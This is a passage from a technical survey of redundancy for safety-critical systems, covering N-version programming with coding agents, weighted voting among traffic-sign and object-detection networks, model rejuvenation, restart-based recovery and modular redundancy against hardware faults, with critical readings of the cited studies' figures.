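Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A reduction by a factor of 17 is excellent for an owner who wants fewer breakdowns, but an error by a factor of 40 could be disastrous if an engineer multiplied failure rates to show that the system is safe enough.

Eckhardt and Lee's model helps explain why voting did so well here. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so most of them were right on every input. Voting helps much less when the individual versions are poor. In one of the UCLA experiments, single programs failed on 27 per cent of the test inputs and three-program votes failed on 20 per cent, although those inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

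Even if three versions are much more reliable than one, they may not be worth their price, because the same money might pay for more testing or a formal proof of a single version. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with such alternatives.

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours gives a figure that meets this target, but the multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently. To confirm the combined rate by testing, engineers would have to observe the pair for something like a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption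 of independence at this level, and that other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

Less extreme targets are easier to check. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software of the main protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. A test laboratory can simulate tens of thousands of demands, so it can measure the failure rate of a diverse system as a whole without assuming anything about how its parts fail together.

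### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming used to be too expensive for all but a few industries, because three versions take about three times as much programming as one. Coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. Two 2026 studies examine whether versions written by these agents fail independently.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five agent systems such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

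Most of the 48 programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different languages and agent systems.

Most of these failures have one cause. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. In a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle that contains all three corners has the longest side as its diameter. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three corners, which is larger, and so concluded that the points did not fit. Such triangles are hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and changing the programming language does not make them easier. The models may also share training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible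 influence on the result.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date for N-version programming with coding agents.

The averages make voting look more effective than it was, because one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173. Since no group failed more than 419 times, the groups without the bad program must have averaged between 112 and 140 failures. Voting therefore removed only about 19 to 35 per cent of failures among these programs, whereas it would have removed nearly all of them if the programs had failed independently. Voting is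 useful against one very bad version, but much less so against a mistake that many versions share.

Nogueira and colleagues covered far more problems. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests, ran them on about 30 more, and simulated votes:

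| Versions in the vote | Redundancy effectiveness, all combinations | Same model only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The share of cases in which every test succeeded rose from 88 per cent for single programs to 90 per cent with three versions and 91 per cent with five. Varying the model helped most, varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt style hardly mattered. Failures were more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted numbers, than on ordinary ones.

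The choice of models made a large difference. The two models whose failures overlapped least reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair of models, at 97 per cent, was still less reliable than the best single model, at 98 per cent. A designer who can identify the best version in advance may therefore do better to use it alone, although the version that tests best on known problems may not be the best on unknown ones.

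Failures that look different could also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of judging a grid by totals such as its size instead of by how its contents were arranged. An engineer who chose three versions because they failed differently on a test set might still end up with three programs that share the same misunderstanding.

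The low effectiveness is partly due to a demanding standard. The calculation treats all ordinary and extreme tests of a problem as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee argued that separately produced versions could be independent only in that case. The twelve models also did not include the largest available at the time. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the figures may change as models improve.

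Both studies concern generated code, not perception networks. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning still applies to such networks, since some pictures are hard for many networks just as some triangles are hard for many programs, but the studies' numbers do not carry over. A contest problem has one correct answer and a precise specification, while a camera network learns from examples and may fail because of darkness, dirt or a pedestrian's unusual coat. Engineers therefore cannot use the effectiveness of 0.43 for contest programs as an estimate for three pedestrian detectors, and have to measure on pictures how often the detectors fail together.

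## Voting among perception models and restoring faulty ones

Image networks share mistakes much as separately written programs do. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks on the same photographs of German traffic signs and tested them on about 6,300 others. AlexNet misread 5.8 per cent of the signs, VGG16 2.6 per cent and EfficientNetB0 1.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have misread about 0.3 per cent. The actual vote misread 2.1 per cent, more than EfficientNetB0 alone.

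The tie rule probably caused some of these errors. When all three networks gave different answers, the system used the one from AlexNet, the least reliable network. A vehicle could instead treat disagreement like this as a warning and slow down.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives the weakest network as much say as the best one, and it ignores how sure each network is. Gao and colleagues address both problems with weighted soft voting. Each network $i$ gives every possible sign $c$ a probability $g_i(c)$, and the system chooses the sign with the highest value of

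$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i(c)$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on how dangerous each network's errors were on a separate set of test pictures. Every possible confusion has a severity score of 10 if it could cause a serious accident (such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80), 1 if its effects would be minor, and 0 if it is harmless. A network's risk is its average severity score per picture, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

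The study's safety metric is 1/(1 + risk), so a network that makes no dangerous errors scores 1. In the main test, EfficientNetB0 made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 pictures. Its risk was (17 × 10 + 27)/6,315 = 0.031, and its safety score was 0.970. The weighted soft vote made 11 severe and 24 minor errors and scored 0.979.

Suppose a sign shows a speed limit of 20. AlexNet gives 70 a probability of 0.9, VGG16 gives it 0.6 and EfficientNetB0 gives it 0.3, and each network assigns the rest to 20. A majority vote would choose 70. The weighted sums are 0.47 for 70 and 0.53 for 20, so the weighted soft vote correctly chooses 20. If EfficientNetB0 had been less sure of 20, the weighted vote would have chosen 70.

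The severity scores are judgements, and some are hard to defend. For example, reading a stop sign as "go right" scores 0, although the car might then enter the junction without stopping. A network that often made this mistake would lose no weight for it.

In a further test on a new split of the pictures, Gao and colleagues attacked the networks by changing pixels slightly. The FGSM attack changes them in one step, and the stronger PGD attack takes ten smaller steps:

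| Method | No attack: correct (severe errors) | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% (33) | 93.0% (52) | 46.9% (539) |
| Majority vote | 97.9% (16) | 97.7% (15) | 61.7% (338) |
| Weighted vote on labels | 98.2% (16) | 97.8% (22) | 60.7% (62) |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% (14) | 98.2% (15) | 62.2% (48) |

EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so a weighted vote that counts only labels always gives the same label as EfficientNetB0. The vote and the network had identical results on unattacked pictures. The third row therefore shows roughly what the best single network achieves. Soft voting avoided 2 of that row's 16 severe errors without an attack and 14 of its 62 under PGD.

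This gain is modest, but the study makes it look much larger by comparing its votes under attack mainly with AlexNet, the weakest network. The study also calls the system's robustness exceptional, even though the weighted soft vote misclassified 38 per cent of the signs under PGD.

A better-informed attacker could target all three networks at once and might do more damage. When the researchers attacked EfficientNetB0 directly with PGD, its accuracy fell to 55.5 per cent, lower than that of the label vote that follows it. AlexNet's results were the same in both tests, so the images used against the votes seem to have been aimed at AlexNet.

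### Deciding which boxes belong together

Object detectors are harder to combine than sign classifiers. A detector marks each object with a box and a class such as "pedestrian", and two detectors rarely draw the same box around the same person. The system therefore has to decide which boxes show the same object before it counts votes.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, group boxes that have the same class and overlap enough. They measure the overlap of boxes $b_1$ and $b_2$ by

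$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(b_1 \cap b_2)}{\text{area}(b_1 \cup b_2)}$$

and use a threshold of 0.5. Take two boxes around a nearby pedestrian, each 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,000 pixels out of 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and they count as one object. At 15 pixels the IoU falls to 0.45, and the system counts two pedestrians with one vote each. For a distant pedestrian in a box 8 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels is enough to split the vote, even though both detectors found the person.

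When a detector misses an object, it in effect votes that the object is absent. If only one of three detectors reports a pedestrian, the other two outvote it, although neither gave a wrong label that the voter could examine. Nagao and Machida compare three rules for deciding which objects to keep. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector reports, the consensus rule keeps those reported by at least half, and the unanimous rule keeps only those reported by all.

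An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Let each of three detectors miss 10 per cent of pedestrians and report a pedestrian at 2 per cent of the places where nobody is standing, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Empty places reported as pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Consensus | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

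A brake assistant such as SMIRK, whose designers worried most about needless braking, might use the unanimous rule, but so many misses would be hard to accept in a driverless car. Real detectors make some of the same errors, so the low figures in the table are too optimistic.

### Measuring what a vote could achieve

The usual score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), rewards finding objects without adding false ones. It applies to a single list of boxes, so an engineer has to choose a voting rule before using it on several detectors. Nagao and Machida propose two metrics that need no voting rule:

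$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|} \qquad \text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test pictures, $E_i(x)$ contains detector $i$'s missed objects and false boxes in picture $x$, and $O(x)$ contains all real objects and false boxes in that picture. Coverage falls only when every detector makes the same error, while certainty falls when any detector makes an error.

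Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one of them finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older versions of these metrics, which score each picture as a whole, would give 0 for both because neither detector found all three objects.

According to the study, the reliability of any vote lies between certainty and coverage. Coverage is an optimistic upper limit, because a voter would reach it only by always choosing the right detector. If one detector reports a pedestrian and the other reports nothing, the case counts as a success under coverage whichever is right, but a fixed voting rule will sometimes choose the wrong one.

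The experiments show that actual performance can fall far short of that limit. Nagao and Machida tested all 35 groups of three from seven detectors on images from the CARLA driving simulator. The group with the highest coverage, 0.947, was RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD. Its mAP was 0.56 under the affirmative and consensus rules and 0.41 under the unanimous rule, all lower than the 0.588 that another detector, RetinaNet, achieved alone. The best mAP of any group was 0.593.

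Coverage therefore does not reliably identify the best system, but it helps in choosing a voting rule. Across the 35 groups, its correlation with mAP was 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under consensus and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. Certainty correlated moderately with mAP (0.47) under the unanimous rule and hardly at all under the others. The study recommends the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high and the unanimous rule when certainty is high.

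It also recommends choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two, which indicates that it behaves differently from them. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD raised coverage from 0.929 to 0.947, slightly more than adding YOLOv11n did, which agreed with them more often. Low certainty can also mean that the new detector is bad, so an engineer would have to check its accuracy as well.

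### Where useful differences come from

Different architectures contributed most in these tests. The detector YOLOv8n had a coverage of 0.806 with one camera. Nagao and Machida then added either more detectors or more cameras:

| Number of versions | Coverage with different detectors | Coverage with different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.867 |
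| 5 | 0.956 | 0.903 |

Adding a second detector helped as much as adding four cameras. But the extra cameras lowered mAP under every voting rule, from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 or less with five. They were only 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of the central camera, but this was enough to hide some objects or shift them in the image. The researchers scored every camera against the objects visible in the central view, so part of the decline may come from the change in viewpoint rather than worse detection.

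Detectors need to differ in more than their version. Three YOLO detectors together reached a coverage of only 0.869, compared with 0.929 for FCOS and SSD together, even though SSD was the weakest of the five detectors whose individual scores the study gives.

Designers can also alter the input without adding a camera. Machida (2025), in a workshop talk, described tests with two networks that read handwritten digits, either in the original picture or with added noise. The system answered only when its two versions agreed. If version $a$ makes an error with probability $p_a$, the chance that both err is

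$$\alpha\, p_a \text{ with two networks and one picture,} \qquad \beta\, p_a \text{ with one network and two pictures,}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the second network also fails on a picture that defeats the first, and $\beta$ the chance that the same network also fails on the altered picture. The better choice depends on which is smaller.

The six possible arrangements of networks and pictures gave wrong answers for 0.33 to 0.84 per cent of digits. Machida expects that combining different networks with different pictures will usually work best in practice. Altered pictures are easy to produce, but noise helps only if it makes a hard picture easier for one of the networks.

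Training the networks on different data could help when one set of pictures lacks something, such as people in work clothes. None of these experiments measured this effect. In the traffic-sign study, all three networks learned from the same pictures, so they could share the same gaps.

### Restoring one model while the others vote

Faults or attacks can damage one model after another until healthy models no longer hold a majority in the vote. Machida reports that in simulated driving, a system with three perception models stayed safe when one was compromised, but not reliably when more were. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines voting with rejuvenation, which restores faulty models.

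Wen and colleagues assume that each model is healthy, compromised or non-functional. A compromised model still answers but is wrong more often, perhaps because a bit flip has changed a weight or an intruder has exploited a flaw in the software that runs the network. A non-functional model gives no answer. They also assume that the voter and the restoring mechanism never fail, on the grounds that both are simple. Both could be part of a formally verified hypervisor or be built in hardware.

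Two events trigger the restoring of a model:

- If a model stops answering, the mechanism reloads it from protected memory. Models that have stopped answering take priority over all others.
- If all models are answering, a timer regularly selects one at random and reloads it, even if it seems healthy. This is the only remedy for an attacker who keeps a compromised model responsive to avoid detection.

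Suppose that models A and C are healthy and report a pedestrian, while the compromised model B does not. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and reloading a model takes half a second. If the timer selects C, the vote may go as follows:

| Moment | Models voting | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the timer fires | A, B, C | Two must agree | The vote reports the pedestrian |
| C is reloading | A, B | Both must agree | They disagree, so there is no output |
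| A also crashes | B | Accept the only answer | The pedestrian goes unreported |
| C returns | B, C | Both must agree | No output |
| A returns | A, B, C | Two must agree | The vote reports the pedestrian |

Even if A does not crash, the voter produces no output for five pictures. In the driving simulation, the car then keeps the same speed and steering, so at 20 metres per second it travels 10 metres without reacting. Wen and colleagues note that safety-critical systems usually limit how many outputs in a row the voter may skip. In a Simplex architecture, the watchdog could enforce this limit by switching to the safe controller.

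If the timer selects B instead, A and C still agree and the vote has no gap, but random selection can pass over B many times. With three models and a timer interval $T$, a compromised model waits 2.5$T$ on average to be selected, with no upper limit. If the models took turns, it would wait 1.5$T$ on average and at most 3$T$. The voter could also select a model that the others have outvoted unusually often, although that model may be the only one that is right.

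#### The reliability model

Wen and colleagues calculate how reliable the system is in each combination of states and weight each figure by the share of time spent in that combination:

$$E[R] = \sum_{s} \pi_s R_s$$

The time shares $\pi_s$ come from a Petri net, a standard way to model random events that move parts of a system from one state to another. A healthy model becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds on average, stops responding after another 1,523 seconds on average, and takes half a second to restore. The timer fires every 300 seconds.

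The error rates come from AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet networks trained on German traffic signs. The healthy networks misread 6.3 per cent of signs on average. To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one weight in each network with a random value, choosing replacements that did similar harm, and the average error rate rose to 24 per cent. When one healthy network was wrong, another was wrong on the same picture about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent if their errors had been independent.

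| System | Reliability without the timer | With the timer |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two models | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three models | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two models appear better than three because the voter may give no output when the two disagree, and a missing output does not count as an error. At these error rates, two healthy models would disagree on about 8 per cent of signs, or almost once a second at ten pictures a second. According to the study, the result is useful only for a vehicle that can safely do without the missing outputs.

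The figures for three models contain a more serious problem. From earlier work, Wen and colleagues quote the probability that at least two of three models are wrong as

$$F = 3\alpha p(1-\alpha) + \alpha^2 p$$

With an error rate of $p = 0.063$ and an overlap of $\alpha = 0.37$, the quoted formula gives 5.3 per cent. But the function they use for three healthy models has a misplaced bracket, $[3\alpha p(1-\alpha) + \alpha^2]\,p$, and gives only 1.1 per cent, almost the same as for independent models. The mistake also makes three compromised models appear more reliable (92.7 per cent) than two healthy models with one compromised (88.2 per cent). With the quoted formula, the figure for three compromised models falls to 79.9 per cent, and each additional compromised model makes the system less reliable, as one would expect.

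In a rough recalculation, the reliability of three models with the timer falls from 0.953 to about 0.92, which is no better than a single model with the timer. Restoring models still helps, because the timer still improves every system in the table, but adding a third model brings little benefit when the networks share so many mistakes.

#### The driving simulation

Wen and colleagues also tested a car on eight routes in the CARLA simulator, each for about 30 seconds, using three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector. To see many failures in such short runs, they set models to become compromised after 8 seconds on average and to stop responding after another 16. The timer fired every 3 seconds.

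With the timer, the car had no collisions in 40 runs. Without it, when the mechanism restored only models that had stopped answering, the car collided in 33 of 40. On one route, they also varied the interval:

| Seconds between restorations | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 2 of 5 |
| 9 | 3 of 5 |

The difference between 0 and 33 is far too large to be chance, so regular restoring clearly helped against damaged weights. But 40 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 7 per cent. The simulated mechanism also selected compromised models with a probability of two-thirds, an advantage that a real one might lack. A random choice would find one compromised model among three only a third of the time. The runs also tested little diversity, since all three detectors came from the same family.

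#### The cost

Wen and colleagues did not measure computing time, energy use or cost, and they leave the balance between safety and computing effort to future work. Three models of equal size need three times the computing of one. Running them in turn on one accelerator also delays the result. Running them in parallel requires suitable hardware, and the small Nvidia board that Martín and colleagues tested had room for only two separately reserved networks.

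If a model is reloaded every 300 seconds and each reload takes half a second, one model is absent for 0.17 per cent of the time. This helps explain why changing the reload time between 0 and 3 seconds hardly affected the calculated reliability. If a half-second reload happens every 3 seconds, a model is absent for a sixth of the time, which weakens the vote more.

### What a clean copy can repair

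Restoring returns a model to its earlier condition, so it removes only damage that occurred after the engineers made the copy:

| Problem | Does reloading the model help? |
|---|---|
| A bit flip has changed a stored weight | Yes |
| An intruder controls the program that runs the model | Yes, but the intruder can return through the same flaw |
| A circuit is permanently damaged | Not if the model runs on the same circuit again |
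| A sticker on a stop sign misleads the model | No |
| The model never learned to recognise road workers | No, because the copy has the same gap |
| The road now contains vehicles that did not exist during training | No |

To make it harder for an intruder to return, Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model that runs on different software. This might also help when a sticker on a sign misleads the original model, if the new one happens to read the sign correctly. A hardware fault needs other measures, such as running the network twice and comparing the results.

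Only new training can correct a flaw that the model has learned. *AdaptAV* (August 2026) describes a system in which the car sends compressed video to a data centre, where a larger, slower model identifies errors made by the car's smaller model. The data centre then retrains the smaller model and sends it back. This can remove a flaw that reloading a clean copy would preserve, but the car then runs a model that the original safety tests did not cover. If the larger model also misses road workers, the retrained model may still miss them, and the new clean copy would then have the same flaw.

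### Restarting the whole computer

Reloading one model does not reset the operating system or other shared software. Fardin Abdi and others have studied restarting the entire computer, which is more thorough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) proposes restarting as soon as the system detects a fault that disrupts a critical program. The computer then repeats the critical work that the restart interrupted.

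The scheduler determines how much work has to be repeated after a restart. If urgent programs may interrupt others, a restart can destroy the partial results of several programs. If each program runs to completion, a restart destroys the partial results of only one, but urgent programs may have to wait for longer ones to finish during normal operation.

Restarting only after a crash does not stop an intruder who keeps the system running. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes a timed alternative:

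1. A timer restarts the computer whether or not anything seems wrong.
2. The computer loads a trusted copy of its software from read-only memory.
3. For a limited period, all outside connections stay off and a safety controller runs the machine.
4. During this period, the software sets an external hardware timer for the next restart.
5. The main controller takes over and the connections come back on.

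With the connections off, an intruder cannot interfere while the safety controller repairs any harm and sets the timer for the next restart. The intruder may break in again afterwards, but that restart is already scheduled.

The machine must stay safe until the safety controller is running. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) relies on inertia, because even an attacker with full control needs time to push a physical system into danger. Engineers calculate how long the system will stay safe, called the safe operational window, and restart the computer before that time ends.

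For a car with free distance $d$ ahead, a simplified condition is

$$vt + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 + (v+bt)\,r + \frac{(v+bt)^2}{2a} \le d$$

Suppose the attacker accelerates the car from $v = 10$ metres per second at $b = 2$ metres per second squared for time $t$. The car then coasts for the restart time, $r = 0.5$ seconds, before the safety controller brakes at $a = 5$ metres per second squared. For the car to stop within the available distance, $d = 60$ metres, the restart must begin within 2.4 seconds of the start of the attack. If the restart took 5 seconds, the car would need all 60 metres to coast and brake, even if the attacker had not accelerated it.

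The method therefore suits machines that change slowly or computers that restart quickly. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, which needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, would fall during a half-second restart. A car's safe window can also shrink without warning if another vehicle moves into the gap ahead. The calculation above also does not account for an attacker who steers the car.

The 2019 Pisa design could avoid most of this problem because its safe controller can control the car while the hypervisor restores the neural networks. The car then doesn't have to coast, although it may have to slow down or stop until the networks are running again. A fault in the critical domain would still require restarting the part that controls the brakes.

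## Running a network twice to catch hardware faults

A damaged circuit corrupts a restored network just as it corrupted the old one, and the computer may never report an error. Engineers can detect such a fault by running the network twice and comparing the outputs, a method called dual modular redundancy (DMR). With a third run (triple modular redundancy, or TMR), the system can outvote the faulty one. Two runs may be enough in a Simplex architecture, because the safe controller can take over whenever the outputs differ.

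Carmakers must keep undetected faults rare. At the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main chip of an automated car must have fewer than 10 residual failures in a billion hours, according to *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022). For a million cars each driven an hour a day, the limit is about four failures a year in total.

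### What one wrong bit does

Most small hardware faults don't change a network's answer. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, explain that many of a network's steps are insensitive to small changes, and that the answer often depends only on which output is largest. If a network gives "stop sign" a score of 0.91 and a fault lowers it to 0.85, the answer is still "stop sign".

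The damage depends largely on which bit flips. Networks often store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which can outweigh all the other numbers in the calculation.

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) reports tests with single bit flips in the memory of three object detectors and two image classifiers. Typically 1 to 3 per cent of results changed, mainly because of flips in the high exponent bits. This figure is plausible because a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32, or about 3 per cent.

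Permanent faults can do more harm than transient ones. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, found that a single bit stuck at 1 could make a detector report nonexistent objects throughout a sequence of images. These false detections covered up to about 83 per cent of the image. A filter that removes brief false detections would not remove such persistent ones.

### SAFEXPLAIN's patterns and demonstrations

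From October 2022 to September 2025, the European Union funded SAFEXPLAIN, a project to make neural networks fit for safety-critical uses in cars, trains and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led its six partners. Running networks redundantly was one part of the project's design, which also covered development processes, supervision and timing on Nvidia's Orin chip.

The project's safety patterns are reusable system designs that differ in how much safety depends on the network. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an official account of the first 18 months, distinguishes three roles for the network: supplying only extra information about safety, intervening in managing safety, and performing the safety function itself. On a road vehicle, these might correspond to warning the driver, requesting braking from a separate system, and determining alone when to brake.

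Supervision components run beside the network and check for three reasons its answer might be wrong. The input may differ from the training data, such as a dog shown to a network trained only on people. The network may be unreliable even on familiar inputs. The picture may also contain too little information, for example when one object hides another. Checking for unreliability on familiar inputs complements the novelty monitors described earlier, which often miss errors on ordinary pictures.

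The project demonstrated less than it announced. In June 2025 it presented its Core Demo, a small system with replaceable parts for running, supervising and diagnosing a network:

| Field | What the Core Demo presentation covered | What the project announced for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | A walkthrough of docking, in which a network finds the target and estimates its position and orientation | A complete demonstrator with test scenarios |
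| Cars | A planned use in assisted braking | The same |
| Rail | A planned use in detecting anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment | The same |

insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), which carries the project's announcement, describes the system as safe by construction with no loss of performance, but gives no measurements to support this. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), the notice for the presentation, more modestly calls the three cases "toy examples". The docking walkthrough shows how the parts fit together, but it cannot show how often they would miss a fault.

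Others can use some of the project's results. *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (exida Development, 2025), published by one partner, describes situations in all three fields that engineers can check a system against. The Barcelona centre released its software for redundant detection, and its researchers published experiments with several cooperating networks.

### Two runs that should match bit for bit

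Ordinary dual redundancy is simple because two correct runs of the same program on the same input should give identical bits. The system can treat any difference as a fault, without having to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

However, both runs can produce the same wrong output. Suppose a circuit in a graphics processor adds small whole numbers, and the bit worth 8 in its output is stuck at 1. If the correct sum is 7 (0111 in binary), the circuit gives 15 (1111). If both runs do this calculation on the same circuit, both get 15 and the comparison does not detect the fault.

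A transient fault can also affect both runs if they execute side by side, since a brief dip in the supply voltage may disturb the same calculation in each. If software starts the second run slightly later, the dip hits the two runs at different points, and their results are likely to differ. The delay doesn't help with the stuck bit, which is still there when the second run reaches it.

The second run can catch the stuck bit if it uses different circuits. A programmer cannot directly request this on an ordinary graphics processor, because the chip's own scheduler distributes the work. The thesis *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy* notes that makers of off-the-shelf chips also keep many design details secret. In *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs*, Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues (2023) control where threads run on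 Intel graphics processors by choosing the size and shape of the workload and adding code around each thread. Their method guarantees that the two copies of a thread use physically different execution units. Earlier software methods, all for Nvidia processors, gave weaker guarantees.

Different execution units may still share memory, a scheduler and a power supply. If both runs read the same corrupted weight, they will produce the same wrong result even on different units. Keeping a separate copy of the weights for each run avoids this but uses more memory. Safety microcontrollers already have pairs of cores that execute a program in lockstep, but according to Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023), doing the same efficiently for neural network accelerators was still an open problem.

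### Comparing objects instead of bits

Changing the input can also stop one fault from causing the same error twice. If a slightly altered picture makes the correct sum 8 instead of 7, the stuck bit does no harm, because 8 is 1000 in binary and that bit should be 1 anyway. Only the run on the original picture is then wrong.

But two fault-free runs on different pictures also give different numbers, so an exact comparison would raise an alarm every time. Caro, Brando and Abella, of the SAFEXPLAIN project, argue in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) that engineers should compare what the outputs mean. If one run detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.91 and the other with 0.88, the two findings are the same as long as both values are above the required limit.

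Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), the software that goes with the paper, applies this to the detector YOLOv4. Engineers can choose from 17 alterations, including:

| Kind of alteration | Examples and default settings |
|---|---|
| Moving the picture | Mirroring, shifting by 5 pixels, rotating by 0.8 degrees |
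| Changing brightness | Gamma correction of 1.5, evening out the contrast |
| Changing detail | Blurring, sharpening |
| Damaging pixels | Random noise, removing some pixels |

In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a pedestrian between pixels 100 and 140 appears between 860 and 900 in the mirrored copy. After the second run, the software mirrors the detections back, and the new box may lie between 103 and 143. Its IoU with the first run's box, at 100 to 140, is 86 per cent, so the two boxes clearly show the same person.

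The software also merges cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one class, "vehicle", so a car detected in one run matches a truck detected in the same place in the other. This is reasonable for emergency braking, but less so for a system that has to predict how the vehicle will move.

The software then combines the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. In their simplest form, voting accepts an object if most runs give it a confidence of at least 0.5, averaging applies the same limit to the mean, and the maximum rule applies it to the highest value. Invented confidences show how the rules differ:

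| Situation | Three runs | Voting | Averaging | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault creates a ghost in one run | 0.99, 0, 0 | Rejects it | Rejects it (0.33) | Accepts it |
| A fault erases a pedestrian in one run | 0, 0.80, 0.80 | Keeps the pedestrian | Keeps the pedestrian (0.53) | Keeps the pedestrian |
| A pedestrian is hard to see | 0.40, 0.55, 0.45 | Misses the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian (0.47) | Keeps the pedestrian |

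The maximum rule is the best of the three at avoiding missed detections, but it accepts a false detection even when two healthy runs contradict it. The centre's example commands use this rule for all redundant runs. Designers who worry about needless braking would do better with voting.

To test the protection, the software can corrupt a randomly chosen operation in one run or the same operation in all of them. The second option imitates a fault that the runs share, the kind that matters most on a single graphics processor.

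The software can execute all the runs on one graphics processor, but according to its documentation, three runs need three parallel computing units to reach full speed. On the drone's accelerator, a second run would take about 9 milliseconds if it had to wait for the first.

Choosing the alterations takes as much care as choosing the combining rule. Many detectors are trained on mirrored pictures, so mirroring a picture changes the numbers the network processes but keeps the picture similar to the training data. Turning the picture upside down, another of the 17 options, also changes the numbers, but a detector trained on few upside-down people may miss them and trigger a false alarm about the hardware.

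### Alternating the camera's pictures

DiverseAV, built by Jha and colleagues, runs two copies of the driving software on the same processor and gives them alternate camera pictures. The copies therefore get different inputs without anything being altered. Consecutive pictures show almost the same scene, but their bits can differ greatly. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96, six of the eight bits change in each of its three colours. In real driving recordings, half the pixels changed at least 8 of their 24 bits from one picture to the next.

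Each copy handles half of the pictures, so together they need little more computing than a single copy:

| Resource | One copy | DiverseAV |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use | 4% | 5% |
| Graphics processor use | 14% | 15% |
| Main memory | 431 MB | 862 MB |
| Graphics memory | 198 MB | 396 MB |

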